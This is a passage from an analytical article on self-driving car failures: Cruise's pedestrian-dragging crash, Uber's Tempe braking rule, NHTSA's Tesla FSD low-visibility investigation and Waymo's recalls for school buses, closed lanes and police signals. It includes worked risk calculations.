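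A human driver could not have reacted in 0.78 seconds either. But a driver who saw the Nissan hit somebody in the next lane would have had almost three seconds to react, and Exponent accepted that some drivers would have braked or swerved.

Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5 to 13 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, which he considers inconsistent with California law. The law he quotes requires drivers to slow down "or take any other action" needed to keep a pedestrian safe, so his reading is debatable. The car had correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane in time. His practical criticism is stronger, because the extra speed left the car less time to respond when she was thrown back.

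### Why the car pulled over

The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

After a fault or a minor collision, a driverless car has to reach what SAE's standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. If another car has lightly hit its side, staying in a traffic lane exposes the passengers to vehicles coming from behind and can block an ambulance. Pulling over is then the sensible response, and many human drivers would do the same.

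Cruise had another reason to keep its cars from stopping in the road. The company had faced heavy criticism because its cars repeatedly stopped in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests this may have influenced the design, but he has no direct evidence.

Pulling over was wrong here because the woman was under the car. Cruise's software had classified the crash as a side impact. It worked out the type of impact from where it had tracked objects just before contact, when the car's own bodywork largely hid the woman from its lidar. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent also found an error in the car's estimate of its own location. If the software had classified the crash correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

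The software never recognised that the car was dragging someone. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel spin. The software registered a traction problem, and the car slowed to a stop. Without that resistance, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

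Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was already pulling over. They could see that it had hit a pedestrian and hear the bumps. If the car had waited those few seconds, a person could have told it not to move. Koopman recommends such a wait after any collision, and the case for it is strong. In *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed its investigation into Cruise cars that braked needlessly or got stuck, NHTSA says that none of the stranded cars it reviewed led to a crash or an injury. The review may have missed harm from a delayed ambulance, so waiting carries some risk, but a few seconds would rarely matter.

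### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff met several agencies that day and played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event. They did not point out the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw only a video that left out the dragging. These findings come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm did not interview any of the officials and could not establish which video Cruise had shown to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

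The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

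### The causes of the two crashes

In Tempe, the software failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. Its designers also had not programmed it to expect people to cross the road away from marked crossings. Even with these weaknesses, the car might have braked in time if the software had kept track of how she was moving, because an object moving steadily into the car's lane is a reason to brake, however the software classifies it.

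In the last 1.2 seconds before impact, though, the software correctly predicted a collision and still did not brake hard. That failure came from the instructions Uber's engineers had written for emergencies, so better sensors would not have fixed it.

The dragging in San Francisco closely resembles the case of the lorry with a stop sign painted on its tailgate. The car followed a rule that was reasonable for side impacts, but this was a different kind of crash. Cruise could have kept the rule and added a check before the car moved, such as asking remote assistance whether anybody was underneath. The software misidentified the crash because of a recognition failure: it lost track of the woman when the Nissan hit her. It also had a gap in coverage, since it did not consider collisions between two other road users, even right beside the car.

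Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "edge case" and "extremely rare", and the company kept its fleet running. The full sequence, in which a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the next lane, surely is rare. But it is much less unusual for a pedestrian to end up under the car that hits her, and this had happened in Tempe. The impact pushed Herzberg under the Uber car, which carried her along, and she came to rest 75 feet further up the road. The NTSB published that detail four years before the San Francisco crash. Any crash will seem rare to a designer who treats its full sequence of events as unique, but the cars need to handle the events that recur across crashes.

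Neither investigation found anything like specification gaming. In Tempe, engineers wrote the emergency rule themselves, and the car followed it.

### Were false alarms a good reason not to brake?

People can still disagree about whether Uber's rule expressed a bad objective, putting a smooth ride ahead of a pedestrian's life, or was a reasonable engineering compromise that went wrong. The evidence is mixed. Designers often limit jerk for comfort, as the NAVSIM benchmark does, and a limit of 5 is very restrictive in an emergency. But Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, and it said it used the one-second delay because extreme manoeuvres for imaginary hazards are dangerous.

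A company that makes its cars brake at every doubtful signal will also hurt people. In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events, justified or not, and concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes involving hard braking. Four of the ten injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Cruise recalled its software in August 2024 to reduce unexpected braking.

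The same figures work out at one crash for every 763 hard-braking events, which gives a rough idea of how often an alarm has to be real for braking to be worthwhile. Suppose every such crash did as much harm as hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph, which is far too pessimistic, and suppose braking at once would prevent the pedestrian's injury. Braking would then be worthwhile if at least one alarm in 763 were real. This threshold would be different at Uber's higher speeds, where following cars have less chance to stop.

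A poor detector could easily fall below that level. If it raised a false alarm every mile and met a real emergency every 100,000 miles, only one alarm in 100,000 would be real, and braking hard for all of them would be reckless. On this reading, Uber made a defensible trade-off for an unfinished system by using the delay to filter out false alarms and relying on the safety driver to handle real emergencies.

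The weak point of the trade-off was its assumption that the safety driver would be watching the road. Uber had cameras that could have shown that she often was not. The NTSB's reports don't give Uber's false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the company can check how much needless braking the delay prevented. After Uber removed the delay, it reported no increase in needless hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. A car needs less than a third of the distance to stop at 25 mph that it needs at 45, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at the old speed.

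The rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable is much harder to defend as a trade-off. After the one-second check, Uber's car would brake hard for a hazard if that could prevent the collision, even though the hazard might still be a false alarm. If an equally convincing hazard was slightly too close for braking to prevent the collision, the car would only slow down gradually. The risk of a false alarm is the same in both cases, so it cannot justify treating them differently. The rule makes sense only under a misspecified objective that counts a collision at 20 mph as just as bad as one at 39 mph, although the slower one carries less than a third of the energy. By contrast, the Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica in 2026 braked hard before the impact even though it could not stop in time.

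## Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD (Supervised) warns drivers too late when sun glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. In Tempe, the alarm in Uber's car sounded too late for the safety driver to act.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the investigation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024, having found four reports of Teslas crashing after they entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. One of the cars, a 2021 Model Y according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, killed a pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), about 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

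On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA also plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

The count of nine crashes is probably too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, says that Tesla filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes.

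As with animal strikes, even a complete count would not allow a comparison with human drivers. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage with and without FSD, but those totals won't separate foggy miles from clear ones.

### An empty road or a blinded camera

NHTSA first asked broadly whether FSD responded properly to poor visibility, but the suspected defect is now narrower. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July to Tesla, defines it as a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. This software checks whether the cameras are still giving FSD enough information to drive.

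Failing to detect that a camera is impaired is different from failing to recognise an object, although the first makes the second more dangerous. Suppose there is a car within 100 metres ahead 30% of the time, and the software misses a fraction $m$ of such cars. If false detections are negligible, the chance that a car is there when the software reports an empty road is

$$P(\text{car} \mid \text{none detected}) = \frac{0.3\,m}{0.3\,m + 0.7}.$$

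In clear air, where the software misses one car in 1,000, the chance that a car is present when the output is "empty road" is about 1 in 2,300. In glare, where it misses 60% of cars, the chance is about 1 in 5. The planner receives the same output in both cases, so it will keep its speed unless it also receives a signal that the cameras are impaired.

Software can look for signs of poor visibility in the camera image. Glare turns a patch of pixels pure white, and fog hides lane markings that should be visible further ahead. NHTSA has asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train two versions of its "Vision Failsafe", and what thresholds trigger it, so the check appears to be a trained classifier.

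In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA learned of more such crashes from Tesla's answers, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA focuses on the warning because the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to compensate for objects that the software misses.

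Drivers may not realize when FSD's cameras are having trouble. Tesla could fairly reply that drivers can see fog without being told about it, and have to watch the road anyway. But low sun may blind a camera while a driver with the visor down still sees well enough, and the car may go on steering smoothly, so the driver has no sign that FSD has stopped detecting traffic. NHTSA thinks that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

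Tesla's publicity may have added to the confusion. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD (Supervised) "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". When a driver asked whether he could text while using it, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A driver who believed these statements would have little reason to watch more closely in fog.

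### How much warning a driver needs

Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, towards a stopped car. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop in time, the driver needs a warning at least

$$t = t_{\text{react}} + \frac{v}{2a} = 1.5 + \frac{31.3}{2 \times 6} \approx 4.1 \text{ seconds}$$

before the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed. Shorter warnings give these results:

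| Warning (seconds) | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 70 mph |
| 2 | 16 metres | 63 mph |
| 3 | 47 metres | 46 mph |
| 4 | 78 metres | 14 mph |
| 5 | 110 metres | Stops 28 metres short |

A two-second warning reduces the impact speed by only 7 mph, because the driver spends most of that time reacting. A driver who has been looking at a phone might need 2.5 seconds to react, which raises the minimum warning time to 5.1 seconds. If the car ahead is moving at 40 mph, an alert driver needs only 2.6 seconds of warning.

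In thick fog, a Tesla has to slow down before its cameras can detect an obstacle. If they can detect a stopped car only from 60 metres, a Tesla at 70 mph will reach it in 1.9 seconds, which is too soon for a warning about the car to let the driver stop in time. The driver could stop within 60 metres only from about 43 mph or less. A warning about the fog can come much sooner, since the fog is visible before the stopped car is.

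### Quieter warnings and counted photons

Tesla began to develop an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Another change in 2024 turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any studies of how it affected drivers. The change seems to have made the warning worse, because a driver looking away from the screen can hear a chime but can't see a message. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often.

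NHTSA has also asked what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether this made the system miss more real cases. Uber faced a similar trade-off in Tempe. *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which Model 3s stopped completely in traffic lanes and other vehicles hit them from behind. A needless warning chime only annoys the driver, so Tesla could set the system to warn on much weaker evidence than it requires for braking.

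Tesla's main answer to glare is photon counting, which Musk also relies on for night driving. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla said in April 2025 that this eliminates the degradation glare causes. It could help a lot where ordinary image processing discards detail that the sensor has recorded. It can't help where the sun has saturated a pixel, because the pixel then gives the same reading whatever else is in front of it. It also can't recover light from the car ahead once dust has blocked it. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for Tesla's view on whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

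### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla used to fit its cars with radar. It began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021 and, according to Popa, dropped its short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Musk argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to drive too. He has also argued that radar added more noise than useful signal, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* recounts. In August 2025 he said that lidar and radar make a car less safe through "sensor contention", in which the software has to choose between sensors that disagree.

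Contention, or disagreement between sensors, is a real problem. Suppose cameras miss 1 stopped car in 100 and raise one false alarm every 1,000 km, while a radar misses 5 in 100 and raises ten false alarms over the same distance. If their errors are independent and the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 1 stopped car in 2,000 but brakes unnecessarily 11 times every 1,000 km. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, false alarms nearly vanish, but it misses about 6 stopped cars in 100, more than it would with cameras alone.

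Software can avoid both of these crude rules by weighting each sensor according to how reliable it is in the current conditions, relying mostly on the cameras in clear air and more on the radar in glare. To do that, it has to detect the glare, and a disagreement between sensors can help. If the radar reports a car 80 metres ahead and the cameras report an empty road, this is evidence that the cameras may be failing. A car with only cameras has to detect the fault from the same images that the glare has spoiled. For the particular defect that NHTSA is investigating, this is a strong argument for a second type of sensor.

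Radar and lidar have weaknesses of their own. At a distance of 100 metres, a radar with an angular resolution of two degrees cannot separate objects less than 3.5 metres apart from side to side. That is about the width of a lane, so the radar may confuse a stopped car with a sign beside the road. Neither radar nor lidar can replace cameras at traffic lights.

Lidar works well in darkness but less well in fog, because fog blocks some of the light in its pulses. In fog that lets 5% of light through over 100 metres, about 22% gets through over 50 metres. But a lidar pulse has to travel to a car 50 metres ahead and back, so the sensor receives only 5% of the light it would in clear air. Fog may also reflect some of the pulse early, as a solid object would. Radar is therefore a more useful addition than lidar in thick fog, where lidar and cameras may well fail together.

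Cost is a weaker argument for Tesla's camera-only approach than it used to be. Potter reports that the electric-car maker Rivian says a lidar costs "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle. He also quotes Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov, who says the safety of camera-only systems stops improving "way too early" as their makers add data and training. Dolgov, like Musk, has a commercial interest in the question, and his remark can't replace a measurement.

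Musk may be less sure in private that cameras are enough. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American site Electrek, says he conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would work better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. It also says he overruled engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

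Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the messages, test records and data behind it. NHTSA's letter doesn't disclose the document's contents, so although the title sounds like an admission, the document could be anything from a safety warning to one engineer's rejected argument.

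NHTSA has asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which its hardware detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and for the accuracy of its speed measurements. The request covers the sensors Tesla has used since 2020, including those in its last cars with radar. If Tesla has these figures, they would allow a direct comparison of its cars with and without radar.

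### What the investigation can lead to

NHTSA uses a preliminary evaluation to check whether there might be a safety defect. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency moves to an engineering analysis when it has enough information to suggest that the problem is real and significant. Electrek (2026) describes the engineering analysis as the last investigative step before the agency either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

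Not every investigation of Tesla has led to a recall. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed one at the preliminary stage because it had found little demonstrated hazard. An investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, led to a recall of 2 million vehicles in December 2023, which Tesla carried out through a software update, according to Dealership Guy News (2024).

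A software recall for the visibility problem could bring back the chime, make the warnings earlier or stop drivers from using FSD in thick fog, but it could not add radar to cars built without it. If NHTSA concluded that a camera-only system can't detect in time that its cameras are impaired, Tesla would have to either restrict FSD in poor visibility or make a very expensive change to the hardware.

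Tesla had until 12 August to answer the July letter and faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day if it didn't. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for the question about false detections to 23 September. The investigation was still open on 6 October, when Potter wrote about it. The public may not learn much from Tesla's answers, because Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents then in the file were fully redacted or were requests from Tesla for redaction.

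EA26002 covers supervised driver assistance, not Tesla's robotaxis. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that NHTSA sent Tesla questions about the Austin robotaxi service during the earlier phase, but Tesla's entire reply is confidential. A separate inquiry, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), concerns whether Tesla properly certified a car that has no steering wheel or pedals. The robotaxis use the same cameras, according to Popa, so evidence about glare and fog would be relevant to them too. But a robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it would have to detect the problem and slow down by itself.

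Potter overstates the connection in saying that the investigation "overlaps directly" with Musk's problem of grey kittens on dark roads. NHTSA's letter never mentions animals, and its definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary darkness on the grounds that headlights can deal with it.

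## Waymo at school buses, closed lanes and police signals

Some traffic rules apply only temporarily. Drivers may normally pass a stopped bus, use any freeway lane and cross a clear junction, but not while a school bus has its stop arm out, cones close the lane or a police officer signals them to stop. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars broke all three kinds of temporary rule, and the company filed four software recalls as a result. Unlike the Teslas in fog, Waymo's cars often had a good enough view. In the best-documented cases, the car detected the signal and stopped, then drove off too soon.

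### Stopping for the bus, then driving on

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus and drove past its entire left side. It passed the crossing arm, near students who were getting off, and then the extended stop arm.

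After a local television station showed a video of this, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by late November. In one, a car drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were being picked up and dropped off. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, saying that its recent software fixes were enough (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Atlanta's public schools recorded six more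 violations.

### The rule against holding up a bus

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features to keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. This is reasonable, given how much trouble Cruise's stalled cars had caused for emergency crews. But while a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

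The features already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September.

A fault like this can stay hidden. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 10 to blocking a priority vehicle and a penalty of 5 to passing a school bus with its lights flashing. If the prediction software estimates a 10% chance that the car is blocking the bus, waiting has an expected penalty of 1, so the car waits. If an update raises that estimate to 60%, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 6, and the car passes the bus. The two penalties were the wrong way round from the start, but the error didn't change the car's behaviour until the estimate passed 50%. Waymo has not said whether its software weighs penalties in this way.

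Waymo says it has changed the software so that it no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This is better than only correcting the prediction, because a later prediction error should not trigger the same behaviour.

In terms of the four causes, the software applied a sensible rule to a situation it had misread, as with the lorry that had a stop sign painted on its tailgate. It also ranked two rules wrongly, which is closer to a faulty objective. Nothing in the filing suggests that a car had learned to exploit its reward.

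Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's own monitoring found this case. Its engineers worked out the cause in October, and every affected car had the fix by 17 November, 56 days after the first case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

### How a software recall works

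Waymo filed the school-bus recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had updated the last car. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, which covers an earlier recall, explains why a recall can follow the fix. Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA once it decides that a defect affects safety, even if it has already corrected the defect. Companies often call such recalls voluntary, but this means only that NHTSA did not have to order them.

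The notice is called a Part 573 report, after the regulation that requires it. The manufacturer must describe the defect, the number of vehicles involved, how it found the problem and what it will do about it. Most manufacturers then write to owners, who take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no outside owners to notify, and it sends the new software to its cars over the air.

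A recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) wrongly reports that the school-bus recall removed 3,067 robotaxis from service. All 3,067 were already driving with the new software when Waymo filed the recall.

A company can also file a report before it has a remedy. Waymo did this in May 2026, after an empty car entered a flooded road in San Antonio and the water swept it away. The company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure. NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

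If problems continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate.

### Violations after the fix

The school-bus recall led to such a query. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The agency said most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix.

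NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the best-documented of these later incidents, which happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car coming towards a school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

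The fix from November could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and sent the agent the right question. The agent was at least partly at fault, although the NTSB has not yet determined the cause and does not describe what the agent could see. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, so human drivers broke the law too.

Waymo could make its cars less dependent on a single answer. Suppose the car's own sensors put the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are still active is

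$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%.$$

That risk is far too high when children may be crossing and waiting takes only a few seconds. A car could send the question to a second agent or wait for the stop arm to fold.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo replied to the recall query that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. A citation requires somebody to catch the car and issue a ticket, and schools were closed for part of that period. The lack of citations still carries some weight, because at least some buses in Austin have cameras that film passing vehicles. The district had counted 20 incidents between the start of the school year and early January, and at that pace it would have recorded roughly 20 more during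 the school months from March to November.

If Waymo is right, most of the violations after the fix happened in the first four months, and something Waymo did later may have worked better. But the published figures are hard to reconcile. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations within a week of the remedy date. If most violations happened after that date, either there have been many more since or NHTSA is counting a narrower set than the district did. The press reports don't give NHTSA's total.

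### Cones with gaps between them

Software can avoid a kitten without recognising it, because the animal takes up space on the road. But a closed freeway lane may be empty for hundreds of metres. If the cones along its edge stand 20 metres apart, each gap is about four times the length of a car, so software that only checks for free space will treat the lane as open. To stay out, it has to recognise the whole row of cones as a barrier.

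Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones in the spring of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Failures can cluster like this because all the cars in a robotaxi fleet run similar software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next probably will too.

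The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one passenger expected to die and that Waymo offered three free rides.

Waymo gave two causes for the Bay Area cases, without saying which applied to which car. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause is another wrong ranking of two reasonable rules, and it is harder to correct than the one for school buses. A car can almost always stay still for a school bus, but entering an empty closed lane can be right if the alternative is hitting a stopped lorry. The planner therefore has to compare the danger of the hazard with that of the closed lane, where people may be working on foot.

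The recall covered 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car down if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures in advance and allow more remote assistance. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Holt (2026) reported on the return at the end of July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

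### Why freeways are harder than they look

A self-driving car that can't interpret a situation has much less time to respond on a freeway than on a city street, although freeways seem easier because they have no crossings, few pedestrians and no oncoming traffic. At 65 mph, the car needs about 70 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard. If remote assistance takes five seconds to connect, as it did after the Cruise crash, the car travels another 145 metres before anybody can help. Stopping in the lane to wait, which is usually safe on a city street, risks a collision from behind on a freeway.

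Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, which draws on an interview in The Verge, reports that Koopman thinks Waymo's cars have had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the company moved to end-to-end learning. A network that learns from examples can make mistakes when something familiar appears in an unusual context.

The explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed from the public record. Clubic reports that Waymo moved onto freeways in late 2025, so there is little earlier freeway service to compare with. The June recall covers software going back to March 2022, and Waymo does not trace the fault to a particular release, although it did so for the school bus fault. Engineers who write rules by hand can also forget to include one about gaps between cones.

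### California bans Waymo from its freeways

The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies, a car news site that summarises Waymo's later filings, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The Machine Record reports that they entered on separate occasions.

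The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car came up behind a traffic break, in which police cars slow the traffic behind them to keep the road ahead clear. The Waymo tried to pass the police cars, briefly using the shoulder. Overtaking slow vehicles is normally allowed, but here the police were driving slowly to signal that drivers should stay behind them. A video of the attempt spread quickly.

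On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving to reduce the risk of its cars entering closed lanes, but three more cars entered them on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then suspended Waymo's driverless freeway operations, effective 11 November, and the decision became public on 17 November. The department said these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into restricted areas, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

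Waymo, which had called the events on US 101 "construction zone encounters", said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. This is limited evidence of safety, because the spring and autumn filings together list only 24 incidents. If each had a 5% chance of ending in a collision, which would be unacceptable with road workers nearby, the chance of no collisions in all 24 would still be $0.95^{24}$, or about 29%. The cars' ability to detect people may have kept the real risk well below 5%, but 24 incidents without a collision are too few to show that. The department had good grounds to act before anybody was hurt.

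The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Austin and Miami. It still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall (26E086) for the closed lanes. The recall has no remedy yet, so the interim measure is to stay off freeways. The cars were still off freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

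The November recalls cover 4,488 cars, according to AutoSpies and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That is the whole driverless fleet, including the newer sixth-generation cars. Some press reports instead give 3,871, the figure from the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver.

### The officer behind the traffic

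Waymo filed another recall (26E087) on the same day, because of a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, the Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

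The software had detected the officer and interpreted his signal correctly, but it wrongly treated the instruction as valid only while he was in view. Just as it needed to keep a record of where the hidden animal was in the KitKat case, it needed to keep a record of the officer's instruction, along with who gave it, which line of traffic it applied to and what would end it. An order to stop normally ends when the officer or a colleague waves the car on. It can also end when the police leave and the traffic lights apply again.

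To tell whether the officer has left, the software has to distinguish a blocked view from a clear view with nobody in it. Each time it fails to detect him, it can update the odds that he is still there. It multiplies them by the chance of not detecting him if he is still there, divided by the chance of not detecting him if he has gone.

If a lorry blocks the view, the probability of not detecting the officer is 1 whether he is there or not, so the odds that he is there stay the same. If the view is clear and the software would detect him 95% of the time, each failure to detect him multiplies those odds by 0.05. Odds of 99 to 1 fall to about 5 to 1 after one failure, and to about 1 to 4 after a second independent one. A car that works this way would have stayed put on 8 May, because the passing traffic gave it no evidence that the officer had gone.

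The car also can't keep following the instruction forever. If a lorry hides the officer as he drives away, the car will block the junction until something else ends the wait. Remote assistance is well suited to this problem because the car is stationary and an agent can replay the video, although the case in Austin shows that an agent can get it wrong.

The crash had a second cause that did not depend on the police. The other vehicle came from behind an obstruction, so the junction was clear only as far as the Waymo could see. A careful driver in that position edges forward slowly enough to stop for whatever appears. The published summaries don't give the Waymo's speed, so it is unclear whether the car did this.

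Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It responded much faster to the school-bus fault. The company has not described how the new software keeps a signal in memory.

### Do the patches add up?

The Next Web counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth, so the two in November bring the total to eight. The first concerned how the software predicted the movement of a towed vehicle, and these are the other seven:

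| Filed | Problem | Cars | Fix completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Utility poles | 672 | June 2024 |
| May 2025 | Chains and gates | 1,212 | December 2024 |
| December 2025 | School buses | 3,067 | November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim limits in April 2026 |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Not yet |
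| November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | November 2026 |

The number of cars recalled mostly tracks the growth of the fleet, so it is a poor guide to how serious a fault was. The number of recalls is not much better, because a company that looked hard for faults and reported them all would file more recalls than one that did neither.

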